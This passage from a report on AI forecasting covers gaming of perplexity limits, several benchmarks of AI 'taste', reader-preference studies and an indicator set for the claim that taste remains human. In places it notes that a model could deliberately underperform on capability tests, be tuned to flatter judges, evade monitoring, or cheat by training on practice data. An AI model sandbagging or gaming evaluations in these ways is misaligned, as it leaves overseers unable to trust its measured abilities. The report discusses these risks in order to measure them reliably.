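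Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and argued against using the measure as a limit. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks for rewards. The table shows the figures Kaplan cited, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The scores combine many abilities.

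| OpenAI model | Perplexity after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

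Kaplan's remaining objection is that perplexity is easy to game, because a developer who wants to stay within the limit has to make its model look worse. According to 凤凰网, he argues that changes to the training process could raise perplexity at almost no cost and without weakening the model. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Manheim, who helped to classify the four mechanisms, considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily do it by deliberately spoiling predictions on a particular text. Perplexity may be a fair measure of companies that want to keep to an agreement, but a poor way to catch violations.

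Even honest companies would need to agree on how to calculate log-perplexity. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token, the second has 0.70 × 1,000 / 1,300, or about 0.54, and looks much more advanced. Measuring per character would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that such adjustments are easy.

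Kaplan still calls perplexity an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it misses at least half the picture but would like every company to publish it, because the trend among one company's models is informative even if its numbers are not comparable with a competitor's. Both positions fit Goodhart's law, because companies have had little reason to distort the figure so far and a binding limit would give them one.

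### What each defence costs

A forecaster can choose indicators that are hard to fake. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states give one another into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic promise, has meaning only by convention, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is something an observer believes to be tied to a state's abilities or intentions, such as moving perishable blood to the front. Good indices are scarce, and many appear late. They also lose their value once the other side learns that someone relies on them. In 1973, for example, Egypt made the call-up of reservists look routine before it attacked Israel.

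Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. If a company has a 0.3 chance of gaming each of three measures, and those chances are independent, it has only about a 0.03 chance of gaming all three. But a model tuned to flatter its readers might win a public vote and also impress expert judges, in which case several measures are hardly better than one. Somebody must also decide in advance what to conclude if the measures disagree. Kaplan wants to add general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would also track how much of the model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. A company under a limit could still deliberately underperform on capability tests, though it would have to deceive more people to do so.

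Withholding the test questions prevents anyone from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Auditors found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. It also says it will invest in privately written questions graded by trained reviewers, which it admits takes a lot of resources. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a company that runs its own model on a test sees the questions. Tests of machine taste have the same problem, and a model can sometimes pass them by a shortcut.

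Audits can detect gaming after it has happened, but they are labor-intensive and imperfect. When OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total. These reviews missed the flaws that came to light in 2026. The later audit used at least six engineers per problem and covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

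A measurer with no stake in the result removes the conflict of interest that Vietnam's district advisers had. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results because the benchmark's own team had run the models instead of relying on scores reported by the companies. Independent measurers still need money and access. A ranking site needs companies to submit their best models, so it may be reluctant to impose rules the companies dislike.

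The forecaster can also set a date for retiring an indicator, since AI tests stay useful for a fairly predictable time. Understanding AI gives the example of the MMLU exam questions, on which the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to GPT-4.1's 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

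Retiring an indicator ends its track record, and nobody yet knows how often the replacement gives false alarms. It also gives a defender of a claim an excuse to drop a measure that has just counted against it. She can avoid suspicion by writing down at the start when she will replace a test, for example after two years or once the best model passes 85 percent of it, whichever comes first. If she runs the old and new tests side by side for a few months, she can also see whether they rank models in the same order.

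## Tests of taste in AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built tests that score taste. Each group had to choose one sense of the word and decide whose judgment, or which outcome, would count as correct. TasteVal, TASTE, IdeaTaste and TasteBench have similar names but measure different things, and a second dataset called *TASTE* (2026) records the preferences of ten professional graphic designers.

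### Taste as choosing good experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test, released in October 2026, covers the last two through eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The model under test only proposes experiments. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code for each experiment, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result before the model proposes the next one. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total. Throughout the run the model sees its score on practice data, but its final score comes from test data it never sees. Because every model works with the same coding agent, differences between runs should come mostly from the choice of experiments.

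The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated a compute multiplier, which is the expert's processor time divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

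The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more. The baseline was demanding because the researchers compared the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

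Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months. Their final score relative to the expert's, ignoring time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right, because modest gains in quality can appear as large gains in speed. In an invented example, each doubling of processor time adds 10 points to anyone's score, and the expert reaches 100 points after 40 hours. A model that is always 10 points ahead reaches 100 points in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, but after 40 hours it scores 110, only 10 percent better. A model that is always 20 points ahead has a multiplier of 4 and finishes at 120. A forecaster who had not chosen her measure in advance could pick whichever trend suited her.

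Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a metric. Each task supplies a score that the model can check after every experiment, whereas a researcher often has to decide what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn concede that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify, that real research seldom gives such clear feedback, and that they did not test the ability to pick problems worth solving.

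When the metric was hidden on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but the results suggest that seeing the metric accounts for part of the models' success. The experts did not attempt the harder version, so the experiment cannot show how much of the human advantage would return when the metric is hidden.

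Another of their checks shows why an indicator needs a human comparison. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. The lack of new components therefore doesn't show that the models have less taste than the experts, and may have more to do with what anyone can do in 40 hours of processor time.

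The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much a result varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The models lacked this habit, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Many scientists would consider the experts' caution part of good taste, but TasteVal rewards it only when it saves processor time or improves the final score.

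The researchers also checked for cheating, and their auditor found none in the final submissions of the current leading models. The most common violation it found elsewhere was training on the practice data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, so outsiders cannot judge how representative they are.

### Taste as agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, tests whether a model can predict which of two research proposals experts preferred. It uses expert opinion as the answer because nobody can carry out every proposal to find out which was best. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

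At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. To get enough agreement, the team had to have researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and also keep only the judgments in which they reported strong confidence.

| Judgments included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
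| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

The team also required the two scores to differ by at least two points, and compared proposals for different questions as well as for the same question. This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a typical researcher would agree with the preferred answer on 77 percent of them. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83 percent.

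The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's result could also be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60 percent. However, its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Both results suggest that it did more than guess.

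That second figure implies that Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The likely cause is a consistent bias. Models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models they tested improved by 17 points on these pairs. Some of the gap between machines and people may therefore come from how the test presents the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, so the team averaged over both orders.

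By discarding pairs on which a researcher felt unsure or saw little difference, the team made the answers more reliable but probably removed many of the cases where taste matters most. In recordings of the discussions, 17 percent of disagreements came from one researcher misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. But another 23 percent came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21 percent from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, both of which are differences of taste. No one has tested whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

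*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced TasteBench, a set of 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, book material and technical designs. Three experts picked the better-crafted item in each pair, ignoring popularity, and were unanimous on 247 pairs.

The team then scored some rules that involve no judgment. Always choosing the first item was right 95.6 percent of the time, because the people who assembled the pairs had usually put the better one first. Looking only for a telltale word in the filename was right 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Without these comparisons, a model that had learned either shortcut would have seemed to have excellent judgment.

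Wu and colleagues fix the first fault by randomly assigning the better item to first or second place. In a test on 107 pairs for which they had the necessary records, this reduced the share with the better item first from 91.6 to 49.5 percent. For the filenames, they recommend removing every informative word and then checking that a rule based on names alone does no better than chance. They also recommend publishing the scores of such rules alongside any model's score.

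Five AI models took a version of the test with the order already shuffled. All five still scored 100 percent on the book, brand and technical pairs, and between 84 and 91 percent on the images. The pairs were too easy, and the team proposes to count a category as unmeasured when every test-taker scores 100 percent. The agreement rule does little to exclude contested pairs. It requires 60 percent agreement among at least three experts, but when exactly three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree, which is enough to pass.

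Professional designers disagree much more when the pairs they compare were not chosen to be easy. In *DesignPref* (2025), 20 designers made 12,000 comparisons between AI-generated screen designs, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than the same model trained on a pooled set 20 times as large. This fits brand consultant Emily Segal's view that taste is relative to the person. It also shows that a machine can learn part of one person's taste, including preferences that colleagues do not share.

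### Taste as anticipating a field

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the papers a research community publishes as evidence of its preferences and judges AI agents' proposals against them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave the agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and asked them to write proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

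The comparison measures how much the works cited by a proposal and a paper overlap. A language model also breaks each document into five features, such as the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan, and another model judges whether the two documents share them. Rare matches count for more, because many papers address the same problem but few have the same plan.

The 2026 papers matched one another on only about 11 to 14 percent of the weighted features, which Zhong and colleagues treat as the human level. The agents reached 18 percent of that level on ideas and 26 percent on citations. They often identified the same problems as the researchers but rarely proposed the same solutions. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals narrowed the gap only slightly.

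Matching a community's papers has a serious weakness as a measure of taste, because the results can conflict with expert ratings. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it the lowest ratings, 22.5 out of 100 against 36 to 47 for the other five. If matching measured taste, the two results should agree, so matching fails the kind of check that Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

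The expert review is more informative by itself. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half published papers and half AI proposals, without knowing the source of each. The papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. The gap was small for presentation (62.5 against 58) and large for the chance of success (71 against 50). Proposals that resembled no 2026 paper had the lowest expected success, which is evidence against the idea that the agents had found good directions the community overlooked.

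However, the reviewers could often tell which documents came from AI. They labelled 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, and 39 percent of the human papers, so any dislike of machine writing would have lowered the proposals' scores. The papers also had an advantage because researchers tend to abandon failed ideas before writing a paper, whereas the proposals were untested. In addition, a researcher publishing in August 2026 could read eight months of work that the agents could not.

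Four of the six models might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, which would make the test too easy. But these four matched fewer ideas than the two older models, so any leak seems to have helped little. The choice of models matters more for a forecaster. The test included small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not the ones that did best on TasteVal.

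Researchers can also compare the range of ideas that models and humans produce. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave those earlier works to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas were motivated by a missing connection between separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. But the prompt listed several papers and instructed the models to look for gaps across them, which encourages that kind of answer, and the human researchers had received no such instruction.

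### Taste as what readers and listeners prefer

The usual test for creative work is to show people unlabelled human and AI work and ask which they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a pre-registered test of this kind. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The judges were 28 of these graduates, who never rated their own passages, and 516 college-educated general readers.

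In the first round, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage as better written. The first-round figures are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Judges | AI working from instructions | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
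|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

A prediction in early 2025 that experts would prefer human prose would have been right in the first round and wrong in the second, which used fine-tuned models. The experts' initial preference seems to have depended partly on recognisable habits in the AI prose, such as clichés. General readers had not minded those habits in the first round. AI-detection software flagged 97 percent of the first-round AI passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

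The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement about quality among the trained writers was 0.41 in the first round and 0.67 in the second, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among the general readers. The general readers' preference for AI writing was an average over people who hardly agreed about any particular passage.

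Defenders of human taste can answer that the imitated authors supplied the taste. A model that has studied all of Atwood's books imitates choices she made. The human competitors were also writing in someone else's style, which may not be what they do best, and the passages were short. These are fair objections to the conclusion that AI has literary taste of its own, but they do less to support a prediction about the market, because a publisher who wants prose in a given style may not care where the taste came from.

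Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a similar reversal in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* Experts chose human writing in 82.7 percent of cases at first, but chose AI writing in 62 percent of cases after fine-tuning. Both papers describe 28 expert judges and the same 50 authors, so a forecaster should not count them as independent confirmation. The later paper adds interviews, in which expert writers who had preferred the AI passages said this shook their confidence in their own judgment.

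A larger study of general readers attracted wide coverage in August 2026. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 participants, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Each person read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, sometimes with a false label, according to *Study*, a news report reposted on a writers' forum. Readers rated the AI stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing, particularly if they believed a person had written them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* notes that they still valued human authorship more.

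The number of readers makes this result look stronger than it is. With 1,682 participants, the researchers could measure each story's average rating precisely, but they had only three human stories. Three better human stories might have reversed the result. The headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) is a far broader claim than six stories can support.

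Some researchers replace human readers with an AI judge, which is cheaper but unreliable. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who did not know the source found human and AI stories about equally good, apart from small advantages for AI on two of 11 qualities. A language model judging the same texts systematically favoured the AI stories. A forecaster should therefore check whether the judges were people or AI before counting a "blind" result.

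Poetry researchers have often asked instead whether readers can tell which poems a machine wrote. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the model's poems as human, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers had picked 18 of the 30 poems that the model wrote for the test, to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, and that choice involved some human taste, as in the earlier example of the critic's excuse.

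*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with a program much simpler than recent systems. Judges trying to tell its poems from human ones were right only 53 percent of the time, though the human poems were better at conveying emotion. Since such a weak program came close to fooling readers, fooling them is poor evidence that recent systems have acquired taste.

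The best-known result of this kind is a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote a poem 46.6 percent of the time. The blogger maxread, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, points out that scoring below chance means people could partly tell the two kinds of poem apart but mixed up the labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses the ratings of 230 of the participants, who had scored each poem before guessing its source, and argues that people tend to assume a person made the work they love. If so, a reader's guess about the author partly reflects how much she liked the poem, so detection tests and preference tests are not separate evidence.

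Results for music are mixed even within one study. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 152 people listened to two human and two AI pieces. They tended to find the human music more effective at producing the intended feeling, such as calm, but leaned towards preferring the AI pieces. Asking only one of these questions would have made one kind of music look clearly better. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reviews earlier work, including an experiment in which people lowered their ratings after learning that AI had composed a piece, and music experts were harsher than other listeners.

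In fiction and music, experts have generally been harder to please than the public, though the gap in fiction narrowed after the models were trained on the author's books. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes conflicting verdicts on AI stories to differences in what readers look for, but notes that the line between expert and non-expert is approximate and varies between datasets. A forecaster who writes "experts will prefer human work" therefore has to say how she will choose the experts.

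A deeper objection to blind tests is that hiding the author removes part of what people judge. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) notes that a text's meaning depends on who readers think wrote it and why. On this view, a blind test measures only the appeal of the words, so it suits a claim about the quality of the text but not a claim that people will keep wanting work by other people.

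### Why the scores disagree

Claude Opus 5 had very different results on two tests of research taste. On four TasteVal tasks, it was about as efficient as the best expert, with a multiplier of 1.12 (interval 0.64 to 1.85). On TASTE, it did no better than guessing. The results are compatible because TasteVal rewards learning from repeated experiments, while TASTE rewards predicting an opinion without feedback.

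Some of the other disagreements show the same pattern. Models did better when the test gave them a clear target, such as a visible score or an author's complete works, than when they had to infer what experts wanted. Results shifted in people's favour when TasteVal hid the metric and when the fiction experiment left out fine-tuning. However, this pattern comes from only a few studies with different models, and general readers preferred AI prose even without fine-tuning.

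The human standard also differs between tests. TasteVal uses the best of two or more experts, TASTE uses a typical researcher on filtered pairs, and IdeaTaste uses a whole community's published work, so "better than people" means something different in each. The table lists what each test measured and the easiest way to score well without the taste it is meant to detect.

| Test | What counts as taste | Judge | Main result | Shortcut |
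|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Reaching a good score with few hours of experiments | Hidden test data | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | Optimising the visible practice score |
| TASTE | Picking the proposals that researchers prefer | Ten AI safety researchers | Best model 60%, researchers about 77% | Learning which techniques these ten people like |
| IdeaTaste | Proposing what a field goes on to publish | Papers from 2026, compared by an AI model | 18% of the human level on ideas | Having seen the 2026 papers in training |
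| TasteBench | Choosing the better-crafted item | Three experts | 100% on three categories, 84 to 91% on images | Choosing the first item or reading the filename |
| Fiction in an author's style | Writing the passage that readers choose | 28 trained writers and 516 general readers | Fine-tuned AI chosen by 58% and 70% | Copying the author's habits from the complete works |
| Six short stories | Writing a story that readers rate highly | 1,682 adults | AI stories rated higher | Competing against weak human stories |
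| Poems by a "digital poet" | Passing as a human poet | 50 humanities students and graduates | Labelled human 52% of the time, against 54% for human poems | Letting a person select the poems |

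## An indicator set for the claim that taste remains human

A forecaster who wants to test "taste remains human" can't simply adopt one of the existing tests, because each measures a different sense of the word. She can build her own set of indicators in eight steps, which also work for other vague claims:

1. Split the claim into readings that could turn out differently.
2. Write a dated rival for each reading.
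3. List observations that might bear on each reading and look up their present values.
4. Estimate how probable each observation is if the reading is true and if its rival is true.
5. Drop observations that are weak, that repeat one another or that someone could easily game.
6. Give each remaining indicator a threshold, a source and a date.
7. Work out what different results would imply, then register the set.
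8. Fix rules for updating and retiring indicators.

### Readings and rivals

She needs only the readings of the claim that people use to make predictions. Three of these can be shown false by a set date, and she names them so that she can track their results separately.

| Reading | The claim, up to the end of 2032 | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| Blind preference | People who do not know who chose a piece of work still prefer a professional's choice to an AI's | By then they have no preference, or prefer the AI's choice |
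| Expert choice | A typical expert still picks the better option more often than the best AI does | By then the best AI picks it at least as often |
| Paid selection | Employers still pay at least half as many people to choose work as they did in 2025 | By then they pay fewer than half as many |

Her indicators will close by the end of 2028, which leaves a lead time of about four years. Someone who expects machines to take over taste in 2060 agrees with the claim on all three rows, and would need a rival claim with a later date.

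All three readings are about choosing, which is different from making. A person who asks a music generator for fifty songs and keeps one is choosing without making, and so is a streaming service that recommends a song by a human band. *Taste Is Not a Moat* points out that apps such as TikTok already combine millions of swipes and replays into something that works like taste, although no single user supplies it. This makes the rival to paid selection plausible.

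On a fourth reading, taste is human by definition. One commenter on that post came close to this view, writing that nobody can teach taste and that it "just… is". Suppose that by 2032 an AI picks magazine covers that every art director prefers to their own. Someone who holds this view can say that the AI only imitates taste. If its covers are terrible, he can say he expected that. A definition cannot be false in the way a forecast can, so the forecaster cannot write a rival to it and has no indicator or forecast. If someone who holds this view adds that art directors' jobs are therefore safe, he is making a claim about paid selection, which the forecaster can test.

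### Music as evidence

Commentators often cite music in this argument because streaming companies publish figures on it. AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10 percent of daily uploads to the French service Deezer in January 2025 and 18 percent that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The share reached 44 percent about a year later, according to MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing*, and passed 50 percent in June 2026.

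The forecaster drops this series because generating a song costs almost nothing, so uploads would rise whether or not anyone liked the songs. She might put the chance that AI's share of new uploads passes 75 percent by the end of 2028 at 0.85 if people keep preferring human choices and 0.9 if they don't, a likelihood ratio close to 1. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) is also inconsistent about the figure, applying the 50 percent to June's uploads in one place and only to "peak days" in another.

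Listening is more informative. Deezer puts fully AI-generated tracks at 1 to 3 percent of plays, and found that up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to these tracks is about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays. Apple Music reports a similar share. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, an executive said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are fully AI-generated, but that they account for less than 0.5 percent of usage. A later open letter from Apple, described in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, said only "significantly less than 1%". A question that depends on a company's figures should state what happens if the company stops giving a number.

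These low shares reflect more than listeners' taste. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, and gives this as the reason for their small share. It also plans a switch that will let users hide AI music from search results. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the switch will arrive before the end of the year. The share could then fall further without anyone's taste changing.

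The forecaster also cannot rely on what listeners report about themselves. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, Wendel (2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one such track. The two groups are different, and a single track was enough to count, but the gap is large. She therefore drops survey answers, such as the finding that 80 percent want labels on AI music.

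Charts may be a better source because they count what people play and buy, but some are starting to exclude AI-generated tracks. An Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 in 2026 and peaked at number two. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that it was still in fourth place on 25 August, when the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) announced that it would bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts and awards. Under the rule, which applies from the chart dated 31 August (ARIA, 2026), humans must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and the main instruments. IFPI (2026), the recording industry's international body, had published similar principles a month earlier and is working to extend them to more than 20 other chart programmes, including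 those of France, Germany and South Korea.

If a forecaster had registered "no AI-generated song in the Australian top ten at the end of 2026" as a sign that taste remains human, the prediction would probably come true because of ARIA's ban rather than anyone's taste. If anything, the ban is weak evidence against the claim, since the industry would hardly need it if listeners never chose such songs. ARIA can also remove tracks retrospectively and withdraw awards, according to DW, so anyone who uses a chart as a source should save a copy on the day.

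People can also game the rules. Shortly before ARIA's announcement, a guest writer complained in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) that the new chart rules ignored AI-assisted songwriting. ARIA does require a human writer, but that is hard to check. Deezer's detector, for instance, looks for traces that AI models leave in the audio, so it would miss a song that an AI wrote and a person sang.

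### Jobs that involve choosing

To track paid selection, the forecaster uses the number of editors on American payrolls, since editors' usual duties include deciding what to publish. The number was 91,690 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The figure for May 2023 was 95,700, with a standard error of 1.8 percent. If the 2025 figure is about as precise, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percent, so the 4 percent fall could be noise. She sets her threshold at 80,000, about 13 percent below the 2025 figure.

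Editing jobs also fell sharply long before AI could write. The number of full-time editors dropped from 143,000 in 2001 to 108,000 in 2005 and was back at 134,000 by 2007, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026). It fell by at least 13 percent in two of the seven two-year spans between 2000 and 2008. These numbers come from a smaller survey of households, so some of the swings are probably noise. Even so, the numbers suggest a chance of about one in four that her threshold will be crossed even if the claim is true.

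Official projections are of little use to her. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of editors to fall by 1 percent, or 1,100 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. But the starting count in its projections, which includes the self-employed, fell from 115,800 for 2024 to 105,000 for 2025. That drop is about ten times the loss the Bureau expects over the whole decade, though revisions may explain part of it. The Bureau calls the effects of AI on employment "highly uncertain".

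Graphic design employment fell more, from 214,260 jobs to 197,830 in the year to May 2025, according to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles the Bureau's data. The forecaster drops this series because the fall is about equally likely whether or not taste remains human. People who claim it will usually expect AI to make the designs and people to choose among them, so they, like those who doubt the claim, should expect fewer designers.

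The number of art directors would be a better measure, since they choose among the designs that others make. Employers had 53,070 of them on payrolls in May 2025, but the projections include 135,000 for 2024, probably because many work for themselves. A company that dismissed its art director and rehired her as a freelancer would lower the payroll count without changing who chose the designs. For editors, the two counts are much closer.

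### The six indicators

She also rejects some of the published tests. TasteVal's compute multiplier has already passed the best human expert, so both sides would expect the same result next time. The returns of an AI venture fund would take too long. She has to design her own tests for two readings of the claim.

In the blind preference test, an AI writes 20 opening paragraphs for each of several hundred story ideas. A working fiction editor picks the best of each 20, and so does the strongest available model. When their picks differ, readers who don't know who picked which compare the two, until there are 200 such pairs. Because the same AI wrote every opening, the test compares only how well the editors and the model choose. The editors' picks will win 110 or more pairs about 9 percent of the time if readers have no preference, and about 93 percent of the time if readers favour them 60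 percent of the time. She lowers the 93 percent to 80 percent because she might recruit poor editors. She raises the 9 percent to 30 percent because, under the rival claim, the editors' advantage could last beyond 2028 and still be gone by 2032.

For expert choice, she uses headlines. Some news sites show two headlines for the same article to random groups of readers and keep the one that more people click. She asks a site for the unpublished results of 300 such tests, and asks 20 editors and an AI to guess each winner. Clicks are a crude measure of taste, but they don't depend on other experts' opinions. The Bureau's description of editors also includes deciding "what material will appeal most to readers".

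All the probabilities in the table are illustrative. They are guesses that another forecaster should replace with her own.

| Indicator and reading | Present value | Threshold | Deadline | Probability if the claim holds (illustrative) | Probability if the rival holds (illustrative) | Who could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' picks against an AI's (blind preference) | None yet | Readers prefer the editors' picks in at least 110 of 200 pairs | 31 December 2028 | 0.80 | 0.30 | The forecaster, by recruiting weak editors or using an old model |
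| Fiction in an author's style, without fine-tuning (blind preference) | Trained writers choose the AI passage about 27% of the time | 50% or more in a new test | 31 December 2028 | 0.30 | 0.70 | AI companies, by training models to please such judges |
| Research proposals, as in TASTE (expert choice) | Best model agrees with the preferred answer on 60% of pairs, a typical researcher on about 77% | Best model at least equals the researchers on new pairs | 31 December 2028 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Anthropic, which published the test and makes the best-scoring model |
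| Winning headlines (expert choice) | None yet | AI names more winners than the median of 20 editors | 31 December 2028 | 0.35 | 0.70 | The news site, by choosing which results to hand over |
| Editors on American payrolls (paid selection) | 91,690 in May 2025 | Below 80,000 in May 2027 | 30 June 2028, soon after the figures are due | 0.25 | 0.40 | Employers, by changing job titles, though few have a reason to |
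| Fully AI-generated tracks' share of plays on Apple Music (paid selection) | Below 0.5% | 5% or more | 31 December 2028 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Uploaders, by faking plays, and Apple, by hiding or promoting AI tracks |

The music indicator is relevant to paid selection because record companies pay people to find and choose artists, and would need fewer of those people if listeners switched to AI songs. The link is weak, so she expects little from it.

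The first indicator supports the claim if it occurs, and the other five count against it. Without the first, the claim would gain support whenever none of the others occurred, even if nobody had run the tests.

### Trying out the results before they arrive

She starts each reading at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. For blind preference, suppose the editors' picks win at least 110 pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. Suppose also that trained writers still choose the AI passage less than half the time, which gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3.

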